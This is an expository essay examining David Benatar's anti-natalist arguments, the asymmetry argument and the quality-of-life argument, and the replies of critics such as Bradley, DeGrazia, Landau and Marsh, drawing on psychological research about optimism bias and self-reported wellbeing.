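# David Benatar's argument that all human lives are bad, and the replies to it

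## What Benatar claims and the two arguments behind it

The South African philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence harms everyone, however fortunate they are. He concludes that it is wrong to have children, a position called anti-natalism. Benatar first made the case in a 1997 journal article, expanded it in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) and returned to part of it in *The Human Predicament* (2017). The 2006 book has drawn many replies, including a 2012 special issue of the *South African Journal of Philosophy* on anti-natalism and the book in particular, in which Benatar answered the contributors.

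Benatar has two main arguments. In the asymmetry argument, he compares existing with never existing and concludes that existence is worse for anyone whose life contains any pain. In the quality-of-life argument, he looks at what human lives contain. Critics have written far more about the asymmetry argument, although the claim that even the best lives are bad rests on the quality-of-life argument.

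### The thesis in the two books

Benatar opens *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) by saying that coming into existence harmed each of us, and more than slightly, because "the quality of even the best lives is very bad" (quoted in Harry Brighouse's 2008 Crooked Timber post, also titled *Better Never to Have Been*). He adds that few of us see how bad our lives are, but he also holds that they are usually worth continuing. David DeGrazia, one of the more sympathetic critics, finds this pair of claims very odd on its face in *Is it wrong to impose the harms of human life?* (2010), though he allows that Benatar works hard to explain it. The abstract on the University of Cape Town's page for the book lists Benatar's practical conclusions: procreation is always wrong, it is wrong not to abort in the earlier stages of pregnancy, and it would be better if humanity died out because no new people were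 created.

By 2017, Benatar was stating his claim about the quality of life more sharply. Iddo Landau (2021), in *Benatar on the Badness of All Human Lives*, quotes him as holding that even the best lives "contain more bad than good", and that although some lives are better than others, none are good in a noncomparative sense. A life is good in this sense if it is actually good, not just better than someone else's.

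A life can be much worse than its owner thinks and still be good. Benatar concedes this in *No life is good*, a short essay of about 2011 from Philosophy Press, and says that the further claim that lives are bad therefore needs further argument. The 2017 claim is also universal, so, as Landau points out, a single good life would refute it.

### Terms

Benatar thinks the phrase "a life worth living" can mean either a life worth continuing or a life worth starting. A life is worth continuing if it is good enough that the person living it has reason to go on, and worth starting if it is good enough that beginning it does not harm the person who will live it. In his example, most people think a life without a limb is well worth continuing, but most of them also think it better not to create someone who will lack one. He sets a much higher standard for starting a life than for continuing one,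 though DeGrazia doubts that there are two separate standards.

The neutral level is the level of lifetime wellbeing at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. Campbell Brown's *Reply to Benatar* (2013) gives the example of Jemima, who exists but never feels pleasure or pain. If pleasure and pain are all that matter, Jemima's life is at the neutral level.

Whether pleasant and unpleasant experiences are all that matters depends on the theory of wellbeing, and there are three main ones. On hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that its experiences are pleasant rather than unpleasant. On the desire-fulfilment theory, it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. On an objective-list theory, certain things such as knowledge and friendship make a life good whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. DeGrazia mentions someone whose chief desire,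 constantly fulfilled, is to count blades of grass. A hedonist will ask whether the counting is enjoyable. A desire theorist will rate the life highly even if it is rather joyless, because the person's chief desire is fulfilled. An objective-list theorist will rate it poorly, because it contains so little friendship, understanding or achievement.

Both of Benatar's arguments assume that coming into existence can harm a person. Ordinarily, to harm people is to leave them worse off than they were before, or than they would otherwise have been. But someone who comes into existence had no earlier condition and would otherwise have had none. Some philosophers respond that a life can harm the person living it by being bad in itself, while others extend the comparison to cover non-existence. Benatar assumes that some such response succeeds, and DeGrazia grants this for the sake of discussion.

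### The asymmetry argument

Take a possible person, X. In one scenario X exists and, like everybody, feels some pleasure and some pain. In the other X never exists. Benatar rates the four resulting possibilities like this:

| | X exists | X never exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Pain** | Present: bad | Absent: good, even though nobody enjoys that good |
| **Pleasure** | Present: good | Absent: not bad, because nobody goes without it |

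Benatar uses the words in the right-hand column in a special sense, which he explains in *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012). Absent pain is "good" in that it is better than the pain in the cell beside it. Absent pleasure is "not bad" in that it is no worse than the pleasure in the cell beside it. Never existing therefore has an advantage with respect to pain and no disadvantage with respect to pleasure, so existing is worse for X than never existing.

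This reasoning does not depend on how much pain a life contains. Skott Brill (2012), in *Sick and Healthy*, observes that it seems to make coming into existence a net harm even if the only bad thing in a life were a single pinprick. Suppose X would have eighty years of bliss and one pinprick. Never existing comes out slightly better, because it avoids the pinprick, and the absence of the bliss would have been no worse than its presence. Benatar accepts this kind of result, and says that the harm stands however much pleasure there is. The only exception would be a life with nothing bad in it. He thinks we should be indifferent about such a life, though none exists.

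Benatar uses an analogy with two people, Sick and Healthy, to make the pleasure row seem less strange. Sick often falls ill but has the capacity to recover quickly. Healthy lacks that capacity but never falls ill. The capacity is good for Sick, but it gives him no advantage over Healthy, who doesn't need it. Pleasure, Benatar suggests, is likewise good for those who exist but gives them no advantage over someone who never exists.

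He does not ask readers to accept the table just because it looks right. His main support for it is that it explains four judgements that many people already make:

- **Procreational duties.** We have a duty not to create people who would lead miserable lives, but no duty to create people who would lead happy ones.
- **Prospective beneficence.** It is strange to have a child for the sake of the benefit to that child. It is not strange to avoid having a child because the child would suffer.
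- **Retrospective beneficence.** Parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, having created that child. Nobody can regret, for the sake of a happy child who never came to exist, having failed to create one.
- **Distant suffering and absent happy people.** We are rightly sad for people suffering far away, and need shed no tears over the happy people who do not live on an empty island.

If absent pleasure were bad even when nobody goes without it, Benatar argues, all four judgements would be hard to make sense of.

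### Is the table coherent?

Ben Bradley (2010), in *Benatar and the Logic of Betterness*, thinks Benatar's ratings fail before any question about procreation arises, because they conflict with how "good", "neutral" and "better" are related. Philosophers have related these words in two standard ways. On the first, a state of affairs is good if and only if it is better than its own absence. If X's pleasure is good, it is therefore better than no pleasure, which Benatar denies. On the second, due to Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa, a state is good if it is better than some indifferent state. It follows that any good state is better than any state that is not good. Benatar says that X's pleasure is good, that its absence is not good, and that the pleasure is no better than the absence, and these three claims cannot all be true.

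Bradley considers two ways to defend Benatar's asymmetry. The first is that the absent pleasure of someone who never exists has no value at all, not even zero, because it is not a state of any person. But the same is true of absent pain, so never existing would lose its advantage on pain. The second is that pleasure and its absence are incomparable, neither better nor worse nor equal. A defender would then have to explain why pain is still comparable with its absence, and Bradley sees no reason to say so except that the asymmetry requires it. He reaches the ordinary conclusion that existing is better than not existing in one way and worse in another, and that a life is worth starting when the good in it outweighs the bad.

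Benatar replied to Bradley, among others, in *Still Better Never to Have Been* (2012). According to Kaila Draper's *Benatar and Beyond* (2023), he replied that the "absence" in the first definition can mean an absence that deprives somebody, and that he has always agreed that pleasure is better than such an absence. This deals with the first definition but is much less effective against Chisholm and Sosa, whose rule covers any good state and any state that is not good, whether or not anyone is deprived.

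Benatar defends the asymmetry more fully in his answer to Brill, where he draws two distinctions. The first is between intrinsic and relative value. Benatar says that, taken by themselves, pain is bad, pleasure is good, and the absence of either is neutral; the asymmetry appears only when one compares pain with its absence and pleasure with its absence. The second is between being good *for* someone and being good as such. Pleasure is good for the creatures that have it, but it does not follow that the world ought to contain more such creatures. He invents "shmersons", beings who would get great pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears. He thinks it would be bizarre to call things worse because there are no shmersons to enjoy it.

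The example is persuasive about pleasure, but it less clearly leaves Benatar's claim about pain intact. If shmersons would also have suffered from earache, nobody is better off because the earache is absent, just as nobody is worse off because the fun is absent. Benatar answers that the absence of pain is still better than its presence, judged by the interests of the one who would have had it. But by that standard, the absence of pleasure looks worse than its presence. Only the condition about deprivation blocks this parallel, and that condition is in dispute. Jasper Lohmar, in *The Problem with Evaluating the Comparative Prudential Value of Procreation Asymmetrically*, objects to accounts of this type on similar grounds, arguing that how two things compare in value plausibly depends on the intrinsic value of each, and that here the intrinsic values are symmetrical.

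Brown adds a case that is awkward for Benatar, in which Jemima has some pleasure and no pain in one world, and more pleasure and no pain in another. By Benatar's own statement about lives with no bad in them, we should be indifferent between either life and her never existing. If both lives are equal to never existing, they should be equal to each other, yet the second is surely better for her than the first.

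DeGrazia criticises the same weak point by appealing to interests. Only actual beings have interests, he argues, so there is nobody for whom the absence of X's pain could be good. If Benatar means that the absence is impersonally good, good for the world without being good for anyone, then by the same reasoning the absence of X's pleasure should be impersonally bad. DeGrazia would mark both right-hand cells "neither good nor bad". The appeal to relative value gives Benatar a partial reply, because he can compare the two scenarios by the interests of the person who exists in one of them, without supposing that anyone enjoys the absence of pain in the other. But he still has to explain why the comparison should work for pain and fail for pleasure, and for that he has to rely on the four judgements.

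### Are there better explanations of the four judgements?

DeGrazia rejects one of the four outright. He says that if a child with good prospects benefits by coming into existence, then it makes sense to have a child for the child's sake. He explains the last two by saying that we can feel sorry for a person who suffers, but that there is no victim to feel sorry for when a happy person never lived.

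Rivka Weinberg put forward a close relative of this view in the 2012 special issue, and Benatar has a good answer to it. Breaking a supposed duty not to create Sad leaves a real person whose interests suffer, while breaking a supposed duty to create Happy leaves no such person. That seems to explain why only the first duty is genuine. But if people keep both duties, only the second leaves a real person, Happy, who has gained. Benatar says that anyone who looks only at broken duties needs a reason for ignoring the kept ones, and his asymmetry would supply it. This counts against using victims to explain duties to create or not create people. It is weaker against DeGrazia's point about sadness, since no one is choosing anything in that case.

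Thaddeus Metz, whose 2011 paper Benatar quotes, proposes a simpler principle, that one may start a life if and only if it would be worth continuing. This principle refers only to the lives people would have and involves no claim about the value of non-existence. Benatar replies that it restates the judgement about procreational duties without explaining it. He adds that his own account is simpler overall because it covers all four judgements, whereas Metz needs several explanations and has none for the empty island. The complaint about restatement is fair, but it will not trouble those who accept Jeff McMahan's view, cited by DeGrazia, that the asymmetry in our duties rests on nothing deeper. On that view, there is nothing for Benatar's table to explain.

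DeGrazia also suggests that our duties not to harm are generally much stronger than our duties to benefit, and that this, together with the value of reproductive freedom, explains the difference in procreational duties. David Boonin reaches a similar result with a principle against making things worse for anyone who ever actually exists. Benatar asks why the principle should forbid making things worse for actual people instead of requiring us to make things better for them. If the answer is that preventing harm comes first, at least in procreation, he thinks his opponents avoid one of his arguments but become vulnerable to the other, because an ordinary life contains so much harm that a rule putting harm first would itself count against having children.

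Others doubt the whole strategy, which is to infer that the table is true because it would best explain what we already believe. Fumitake Yoshizawa criticises this inference in *The Wrong Inference to the Best Explanation for Anti-Natalism* (2025), and Lohmar argues that an asymmetry in comparative value cannot explain our procreative duties. In *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating* (2012), Bradley challenges one of the beliefs the table is meant to explain. He argues that having strong reasons against creating badly-off people, but no strong reasons for creating well-off ones, conflicts with a plausible principle of rational choice, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Roughly, that principle holds that the choice between two options should not depend on whether a third is available. If Bradley is right, the first of the four judgements is a poor basis for Benatar's argument.

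Unusually, Draper accepts all four cells but denies the conclusion. Draper holds that pain is bad unconditionally, while pleasure has value only if the person exists at some time. Suppose Jane Doe's life would be exceptionally happy. By the standards that apply if she exists, her life is far better than non-existence, but by those that apply if she never exists, her pleasure has no value and non-existence is better. Draper sees no reason to prefer either set of standards and concludes that the two outcomes are incomparable, so it is not better for Jane never to have been. For a miserable life, both sets of standards favour non-existence, which preserves the judgement about duties. This is probably the simplest option for someone who finds the four judgements compelling and the pinprick result absurd, though it requires accepting that the standards of value depend on who exists.

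### The quality-of-life argument

Even if the asymmetry argument worked, it would show only that coming into existence is a harm, and a very small harm would hardly make having children wrong. Benatar uses the quality-of-life argument to show how large the harm is, and he also offers it as a separate reason to accept the same conclusion. The argument has three steps.

1. People's reports of how well their lives are going are unreliable. Most people have an optimism bias, they adapt to misfortune, and they judge their lives by comparison with other people's, so that troubles common to everyone drop out of view.
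2. Those reports miss a great many bad things. Once we count them, Benatar argues, lives turn out far worse than people think on any of the three theories of wellbeing, and starting such a life is a serious harm.
3. Even if the first two steps fail, every new person runs a real risk of terrible suffering, and it is the parents who impose that risk. Benatar compares this to Russian roulette with the gun pointed at the child. If the asymmetry argument works, every chamber is loaded. If it does not, some still are.

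None of this depends on the table. Bradley holds that a life is worth starting whenever the good in it outweighs the bad, and Benatar argues in 2017 that no human life passes that test. If Benatar is right about the balance, Bradley's test rules out every birth, without any unusual claim about absent pleasures. The third step requires even less, since it would hold even if many lives were good. DeGrazia rejects the asymmetry, but he treats the quality-of-life argument as independent of the asymmetry and answers it separately.

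Because this argument does not rely on the asymmetry, a single pinprick is no longer enough to prove Benatar's case. He has to show that the bad outweighs the good in even the happiest lives. Draper does not think Benatar is right about this, but worries that his own doubt may be an optimist's error. If people do overrate their lives, the example of Jane Doe may be unrealistic as well as hypothetical.

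## Can people be wrong about how good their lives are?

Most people say that their lives go well. *Most People Are Happy* (1996), by Ed Diener and Carol Diener, found that average reported wellbeing was above neutral in 86 per cent of the 43 countries with nationally representative surveys that it examined. Some surveys ask a single question, with answers such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". Others use the Satisfaction With Life Scale, which Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985. People rate five statements, such as that the conditions of their life are excellent, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Someone who is neutral about all five scores 20 out of 35.

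Benatar accepts that people give these favourable answers, but he thinks three well-known features of human psychology explain them better than the quality of people's lives does.

### Optimism, adaptation and comparison

The most influential of the three, according to *Better Never to Have Been*, is the Pollyanna principle, the tendency to recall, expect and report good things more readily than bad ones. Benatar also calls this an optimism bias, though many psychologists use that term only for expectations about the future. When researchers ask people to recall events from throughout their lives, they list many more good ones than bad. People also expect too much of the future. Landau's examples are overrating one's chances of finding a well-paid job and underrating one's chances of dying in a car accident. When people report on their present lives, few describe themselves as "not too happy",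 and most believe they are better off than the average person.

Benatar relies here on two reviews of the psychological literature. Margaret Matlin and David Stang's *The Pollyanna Principle* (1978) covers language, memory and thought. Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown's *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988) describes three "positive illusions": an inflated view of oneself, an exaggerated sense of control and unrealistic optimism about the future. Matlin and Stang found that the percentage of experiences people perceive as pleasant hardly varies between normal populations. By itself, that result could mean that everyone shares a bias or that most experiences are pleasant.

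Benatar adds that people's reports of their wellbeing depend little on things we would expect to matter. Within a country, the poor say they are nearly as happy as the rich, and people's physical symptoms predict their reported wellbeing less well than their own opinion of their health does. But this is evidence against the reports only if income and symptoms matter as much to how well a life goes as Benatar supposes.

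Adaptation is the return of a person's sense of wellbeing towards its earlier level after their circumstances change. After a misfortune, people are much less satisfied at first, but their satisfaction recovers as they adjust their expectations, even if their circumstances haven't improved. Benatar infers that people's sense of wellbeing reflects recent changes in their wellbeing better than its actual level. The philosopher Jason Marsh (2014), in *Quality of Life Assessments, Cognitive Reliability, and Procreative Responsibility*, cites research by Eunkook Suh, Ed Diener and Frank Fujita (1996) for the claim that almost nothing bad affects most people for longer than three months.

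The best-known study of adaptation found less of it than its reputation suggests. Philip Brickman and colleagues (1978) compared 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and a comparison group of 22. On a scale from 0 to 5, the accident victims rated their present happiness at 2.96, which is above the midpoint but well below the comparison group's 3.82. Landau cites later work, including a 2006 review by Diener and two colleagues, in which many people adapted only partly or not at all. Benatar replied in 2017 that his argument requires only that some adaptation occurs and is sometimes significant, and that nobody disputes this. Landau answers that such adaptation shows only that people's reports are imperfect, and that imperfect reports can still be a good guide.

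Adaptation makes people misjudge their lives only on some theories of wellbeing. If a paralysed man feels as cheerful as he did before his paralysis, then according to hedonism his life is going as well as it was, and he is right to say so. Benatar needs a theory on which the man has lost something that no longer affects how he feels. Marsh discusses an example of Dan Moller's that makes such a theory attractive. Many widowed people find a new partner within months, and the resilience that spares them pain may also keep them from appreciating how much they have lost.

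Benatar's third factor is comparison. People judge how well they are doing largely by how others are doing, so their reports are a better guide to their relative position than to how good their lives actually are. A trouble that everyone shares, such as daily tiredness, changes nobody's relative position and so does not affect the judgement. Landau doubts that comparison hides shared troubles completely. If an epidemic left everybody in pain, he says, people would probably rate their lives lower, even though their relative positions had not changed. That is plausible, but an epidemic would be a new trouble, while the troubles Benatar has in mind have always been there, so adaptation could hide them even if comparison did not.

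Landau also finds a tension between adaptation and comparison. If people judge their lives by comparing themselves with others, a lottery winner should keep feeling better off, because winning changes how they compare. But Benatar says that people adapt to such changes. Both can be true if each factor has only a partial effect, but then each distorts people's judgements less.

Benatar says that only the Pollyanna principle clearly raises people's reports of how good their lives are. Adaptation and comparison can also lower these reports, because people get used to good fortune as well as bad, and compare themselves with the better off as well as the worse off. He replies that adaptation and comparison start from a level that optimism has already raised, and that people more often compare themselves with those who are worse off. When they do lower the reports, he thinks they reduce the optimism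 without removing it.

He also has an evolutionary explanation for these tendencies. They discourage suicide and encourage reproduction, so natural selection would not usually favour pessimists. Marsh quotes the philosopher Sharon Street, who expects evolution to have put "overwhelming pressure" on creatures to judge that their lives are valuable. In *Narrative Self-Deception*, Vinding quotes Thomas Metzinger's bolder conjecture that the higher levels of the mind's model of itself may serve mainly to keep the organism going with an unrealistically optimistic inner story.

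If these accounts are right, people would think well of their lives whether or not their lives were good. Their favourable judgements are therefore weaker evidence that their lives are good than they seemed. But they are not evidence that their lives are bad, because selection would favour cheerfulness in creatures with good lives too.

### From a biased report to a bad life

Suppose that what people report is the true level of their wellbeing plus an error:

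report = true level + error

Evidence of an optimism bias shows that people overrate their lives, but not by how much. Suppose someone rates their life at +3, where 0 is neutral. If they overrate it by 1 point, its true level is +2, and it is still good. If they overrate it by 5 points, its true level is −2, and they have mistaken a bad life for a good one. Benatar needs the error to be greater than 3 points, and because evidence of the bias doesn't establish that, he goes on to examine what lives contain.

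Larger surveys may average out errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that everyone makes in the same direction. Marsh mentions, for example, that the weather on a particular day can affect how people judge their whole lives, but that in a big enough sample one person's rainy day may offset another's sunny one.

The equation also helps in assessing an argument from *Life is Good* (2012), Saul Smilansky's reply to Benatar in the special issue. Smilansky points out that people report more happiness in countries where life is better, so their reports seem to reflect reality. The differences between countries are large, and Marsh cites national averages as low as 3.2 out of 10. But suppose that people in one country report 3 and people in another report 1. If everyone's error is 1, the true levels are +2 and 0. If everyone's error is 5, they are −2 and −4. The gap is 2 in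 both cases, so people's reports can rank the two countries correctly while being wrong about whether life in either is good. Marsh accepts this answer on Benatar's behalf. Smilansky's evidence still rules out the more extreme view that self-reports contain no information about how people live.

Landau thinks psychologists already have a fair idea of the size of the error. In 1994 Taylor and Brown, on whose earlier review Benatar relies, wrote that positive illusions are typically mild, because other people tolerate modest illusions but not large ones. Taylor later wrote that people's expectations have "relative, if not absolute, accuracy". Landau concludes that someone who rates their life as excellent probably has a good or very good one.

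Benatar can reply that he already grants relative accuracy. Psychologists can measure an illusion when they have something to check it against, such as how often people have accidents, but they have no way to check where the neutral level of a life lies. Landau's point is still a challenge to Benatar. If the bias is mild wherever researchers can measure it, that is some reason to expect it to be mild where they cannot, and Benatar needs a reason to think otherwise.

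### Is the bias universal, and is all of it real?

Trisel (2012), in *How Best to Prevent Future Persons From Suffering*, questions whether people in general have an optimism bias. He notes that much of the evidence comes from students. The participants in one of Matlin's studies of the Pollyanna principle, for example, were young, white, middle-class students from New York State. Jeffrey Arnett analysed papers published from 2003 to 2007 and found that in one leading social psychology journal, 67 per cent of the American samples and 80 per cent of those from other countries consisted solely of psychology undergraduates.

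Trisel also cites cross-cultural work. Steven Heine and Darrin Lehman compared Canadian and Japanese students in 1995 and suggested that biases in one's own favour might be normal only in Western cultures. Other researchers found that many Japanese students expect bad events to happen to themselves more than to others. Trisel concludes that the studies show at most that many Western psychology students have an optimism bias.

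Benatar has a good answer to the objection about students. Arnett counted psychological studies of every kind, not just studies of optimism. A few lines after a sentence that Trisel quotes, Taylor and Brown say that researchers have also documented all three illusions outside colleges. Matlin and Stang mention children and mill-workers, and report only one exception to the pattern among normal populations.

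Benatar's answer about Japan is less convincing. He fairly points out that the Japanese studies tested only forecasts, not memory or present judgement. He adds that people without an optimism bias may still misjudge their lives because of adaptation and comparison. But by his own account, those two factors favour cheerful reports mainly because they start from an optimistic baseline, which people without the bias would lack. Lastly, he suggests that people free of all three tendencies might judge their lives accurately and unfavourably. That is possible, but he does not identify any group that does.

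Psychologists also dispute how much of the optimism in people's forecasts comes from the way researchers measure it. Researchers often ask people whether a misfortune is more or less likely to happen to them than to the average person, and treat a group as biased if its answers lean towards "less likely". Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that accurate people can produce this result. Suppose an illness will strike one person in ten, and everyone knows whether they will get it. Nine people correctly say their risk is below average, and one correctly says it is above. On a scale that runs equally far in both directions, the group looks optimistic, though nobody has made a mistake. For a rare piece of good luck, such as a lottery win, the same method would make accurate people look pessimistic.

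This objection weakens one kind of evidence for the bias. It does not affect the evidence about memory, and it doesn't easily explain why Canadian and Japanese students differ, since the method should distort both groups' answers. It does count against the popular argument that most people cannot be better off than average, because they can be if a minority is much worse off.

### Asking people how they feel now

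Psychologists can avoid much of the problem of faulty memories and rosy forecasts through experience sampling, in which they prompt people at random moments and ask how they feel right then. In *Better Never to Have Been* Benatar grants that people cannot be mistaken about whether a present mental state is positive or negative, although they can be mistaken about how much of their lives such states take up. He would have evidence for his view that did not depend on any theory of bias if most sampled moments turned out to be unpleasant, but if most were pleasant, he could not easily attribute the result to selective memory.

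Marsh reports one such study, which he takes from the philosopher Dan Haybron. The average participant felt negative emotions more than a third of the time. Haybron finds this rather high, and wonders how happy people can be if they spend a third of the day sad, angry, afraid, stressed or exhausted. The figure is worse than most people would guess about themselves, but it falls well short of supporting Benatar's conclusion, since participants still seem to spend most of the day free of such emotions, even if some of that time is neutral. Marsh also reports that in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, all but 24 per cent of people report more positive than negative experiences on an average day, though these are judgements about a whole day and so involve memory.

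Counting moments cannot settle the matter, because an hour of agony may outweigh many hours of mild contentment. People are also unlikely to answer prompts during the worst times of their lives, and a study that lasts a few weeks will usually miss a participant's final illness. Benatar's concession covers only whether a present state is good or bad, not how good or bad it is. Someone who feels well may still choose 7 on a scale when 5 would be more accurate, because choosing a number involves comparing the present with other times or other people.

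The concession also matters most if hedonism is true. Benatar says that on the desire-fulfilment theory, people can be wrong even about the present, because they may believe a desire has been fulfilled when it has not.

Haybron doubts that people are good judges even of their present feelings, and Marsh agrees with him against Benatar. A sharp pain is hard to miss, but anxiety or low spirits can affect a person's whole day without their noticing. This makes reports of present feelings less certain, but it doesn't show that they are too favourable, since people may also fail to notice that they are quietly content.

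### How much weight does a person's own verdict carry?

DeGrazia grants that people inflate their ratings, and thinks there is much more truth in Benatar's account than most readers appreciate. But he objects that Benatar overrides people's judgements about the value of their own lives, which he calls "value theory paternalism". In his view, people's lives and projects are valuable for them, to a significant extent, because they value them. In the equation, a favourable view of one's life therefore raises the true level as well as the reported one, which limits the gap between them. People can still be wrong, but nearly everyone is glad to have come into existence, and DeGrazia would need a compelling explanation of how they could all be so badly mistaken before setting their judgement aside.

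Benatar gives two arguments against deferring to people's judgements of their own lives. In *No life is good* he compares these with people's judgements of their own character. Very few people think they are bad, so if we trusted their judgements, we would have to conclude that there are very few bad people. In his 2006 book he argues that being glad to have been born does not make it better to have been born. A person may be glad of it at one time and regret it at another, perhaps in extreme agony, but it cannot be both better and worse, all things considered, that this person came into existence.

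The second argument shows that people can be wrong about how good their lives are, but DeGrazia does not deny this. He says only that their valuing their lives counts for a good deal. Cases in which contentment seems insufficient support Benatar better. Marsh mentions happy slaves, whose satisfaction does not reassure us that their lives are going well. Landau expects Benatar to say that a good life must be good as well as seem good, and many people agree. They would not want merely to feel as if they had written an important novel. These cases show that people's approval of their lives is not enough, but they do not show how much it contributes. As for the word "paternalism", Benatar would not make people's decisions for them. He thinks we may say that someone overrates her life, but that she should, where possible, decide whether to end it.

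Landau tries to avoid the dispute about self-assessment. He argues that these biases distort how people judge themselves, so they give us no reason to distrust our judgements of other people's lives. If we can see that some of those lives are good, Benatar's universal claim is false. An obvious objection is that we learn how others are doing largely from what they tell us. Landau replies that the research concerns matters outsiders can check, such as a person's health, knowledge or chances of having an accident.

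Landau's appeal to judgements about other people's lives works better for health than for private unhappiness. If people overlook a trouble in their own lives because everyone has it, they will probably overlook it in other people's lives too, and Landau does not remove this difficulty. But he is right that Benatar can't dismiss such judgements altogether, because Benatar's own survey of human life consists mostly of judgements about other people.

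### Marsh's sceptical alternative

Marsh takes the biases as seriously as Benatar does, and adds to them. He says many people, including some atheists, feel that their misfortunes happen for a reason, which makes them easier to accept. He also describes Bob Shoemaker, a prisoner of war in Vietnam for eight years, three of them in solitary confinement. Shoemaker was severely tortured, but says he gained something from the experience and would not now erase it. He may have learned something others have not, or he may be deceived.

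Marsh then supposes, for the sake of argument, that people would believe their lives were good even if they were bad. He argues that it still would not follow that their lives are bad. If we were living in a computer simulation like the one in *The Matrix*, we would still believe that we were not, but that is no reason to conclude that we are in one. He adds that people may underrate their lives in some respects, because they forget many decent films and good conversations with strangers and soon take good things for granted.

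Marsh takes two other possibilities seriously. Many lives may be too hard to assess for anyone to say confidently whether they are good. Or it may be clear enough that many lives are thoroughly mixed, and so less than good. Either possibility would be a problem for prospective parents who accept Jeff McMahan's view that having a child is usually permissible because one can reasonably expect the good in the child's life to significantly outweigh the bad. Marsh claims only that we cannot take for granted that most parents meet this standard, without claiming to have shown that most fail it.

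One response, in the style of the philosopher G. E. Moore, is that most people plainly have good lives, and that this is more certain than any argument against it. Marsh thinks this response has some force, and that Benatar is too quick to call it dogmatic. But Marsh is inclined to reject it here, because some philosophers hold that we need stronger evidence to know something when more is at stake, and having a child imposes serious suffering on someone who has not agreed to it. The same caution applies to Benatar, who needs to explain how he can know that every life is bad if people are such poor judges of how good their lives are.

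## Does every life contain more bad than good?

Benatar distrusts people's judgments of their own lives, so in *Better Never to Have Been* he examines what human lives ordinarily contain. He doesn't have to say which of the three theories of wellbeing is correct, because he argues that life goes badly on all of them.

### Hunger, tiredness and other discomforts

On hedonism, Benatar mainly argues that people overlook how much of an ordinary day is mildly unpleasant. In a passage that Trisel quotes, Benatar lists hunger, thirst, a full bladder or bowel, tiredness, stress, itching and being too hot or too cold, and says people have such feelings at least daily. His 2017 list also includes colds, allergies, queues and bureaucracy.

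Benatar distinguishes pleasures of relief from intrinsic pleasures. Drinking when thirsty is pleasant mainly because it ends the thirst, whereas someone can enjoy music without having suffered beforehand. If a pleasure only ends a discomfort, a life that contains both is hardly better than one that contains neither. Many pleasures are of both kinds. A good dinner, for example, ends hunger and also tastes good. The distinction is a reason not to count relief as pure gain, but it doesn't show that intrinsic pleasures are few or weak.

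Benatar asks how often we feel "neither too hot nor too cold, but exactly right". DeGrazia answers that he isn't sure, because most of the time he pays no attention to how he feels physically. He can feel fine while having some mildly disagreeable sensations, and a person on a diet may even welcome a pang of hunger. DeGrazia concludes that the best versions of hedonism are based more on people's attitudes than on their sensations. He cites Fred Feldman, who thinks it matters most whether people take pleasure in what they are doing and in their lives. Many people are more or less satisfied with their lives, so on this version many lives are rather good.

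DeGrazia is most convincing about discomforts that nobody notices, since these are hardly unpleasant experiences. His appeal to satisfaction would make Benatar's evidence of bias matter much less, because an optimist who is pleased with life for poor reasons would still have a good life. But it is harder to accept, because it would also mean that Marsh's happy slaves have good lives.

Landau answers Benatar without redefining pleasure. He describes people he calls "good lifers", who have close relationships, appealing work, reasonable health and some financial security, and typically no severe chronic pain. He thinks there are many of them in industrialised countries. In their lives, he says, love, friendship, knowledge and achievement easily outweigh being hungry before lunch. Benatar argues that a species that had never felt our daily discomforts would take them more seriously than we do.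 Landau accepts that these discomforts make some difference, but not enough to turn a good life into a bad one. He seems right. Creatures new to hunger might be surprised by how often we feel it, but they would have no reason to think it as bad as losing a friend.

Trisel argues that many of the experiences on Benatar's list protect us. People born unable to feel pain burn and bruise themselves, bite deep into their tongues and often die in childhood. A painless warning might not work as well. The physician Paul Brand gave patients who could not feel pain sensors that set off a piercing sound or blinking lights, but they ignored or interrupted the signals. Benatar replies that pain can be useful and still be bad in itself, and that some pain has no use, such as the pain of labour, the last stages of cancer and, for most of human history, kidney stones. This is a good answer because the question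 is how much bad a life contains, and that includes pain that is useful.

Trisel and Benatar also disagree about how common serious pain is. Trisel cites a World Health Organization study in which 22 per cent of primary care patients had suffered persistent pain in the previous year, and stresses that 78 per cent had not. Benatar points out that the risk over a lifetime is much higher than in one year. But a person can have a long spell of pain and still have a life that is good on balance.

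### Fulfilled and frustrated desires

Benatar also thinks life goes badly on the desire-fulfilment theory. We rarely get what we want as soon as we want it, so even a desire we eventually fulfil leaves us frustrated for a while. We never fulfil some desires at all. We may lose what we had, such as our youth or our health, and when we satisfy one desire, another usually takes its place. By 2017 he was claiming that people have more unfulfilled desires than fulfilled ones.

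Landau doubts Benatar's claim that our frustrated desires outnumber our fulfilled ones. He quotes Marsh's remark that billions of people want to spend time with their families, talk to their friends and enjoy good meals, and do so. He also thinks we learn little from merely counting desires. Thomas Edison is said to have failed more than nine thousand times before he developed an effective battery. If each failure frustrated a desire, Edison had about nine thousand frustrated desires and one fulfilled one, which would make the project a disaster for him. Landau finds it more plausible that Edison had one central desire, to develop the battery, and many minor desires that a particular trial would succeed. Edison fulfilled the central desire, and his life went better for it.

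DeGrazia ranks desires in a similar way. Wanting to raise a family, have a decent career or stay healthy into old age matters far more than wanting to be slightly warmer. Someone who fulfils several important desires can be doing well even if they never fulfil many small ones.

This is a strong reply to the argument from numbers, but many people also fail to fulfil central desires, such as the desire to stay healthy into old age. Benatar adds that people want to live as long as possible, unless life ceases to be worth continuing. So they either die while they still want to live, or live until their lives are so bad that they no longer want to. If important desires count for more, the desire to keep living should count heavily. But it is only one desire, and a person may have spent decades fulfilling others.

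Benatar also says that people limit their desires to what they can get. Hardly anyone sets out to know everything or to live for hundreds of years, and if people had such goals, their lives would no longer seem good to them. But on the desire-fulfilment theory, only the desires people actually have count. Someone who does not want to know everything is not frustrated by failing to. To treat their lack of knowledge as a loss, Benatar must appeal to what would be good for people whether or not they want it, as an objective-list theory does.

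### Are the lists too easy on us?

Benatar complains that philosophers' lists of objective goods are objective only in that they apply to everyone alike. He says philosophers draw up these lists so that at least some people can do well. For example, nobody lives to 240, so we don't think dying before that age makes a life worse. Benatar would judge human life *sub specie aeternitatis* (from the standpoint of eternity), by a standard that does not take human limits for granted.

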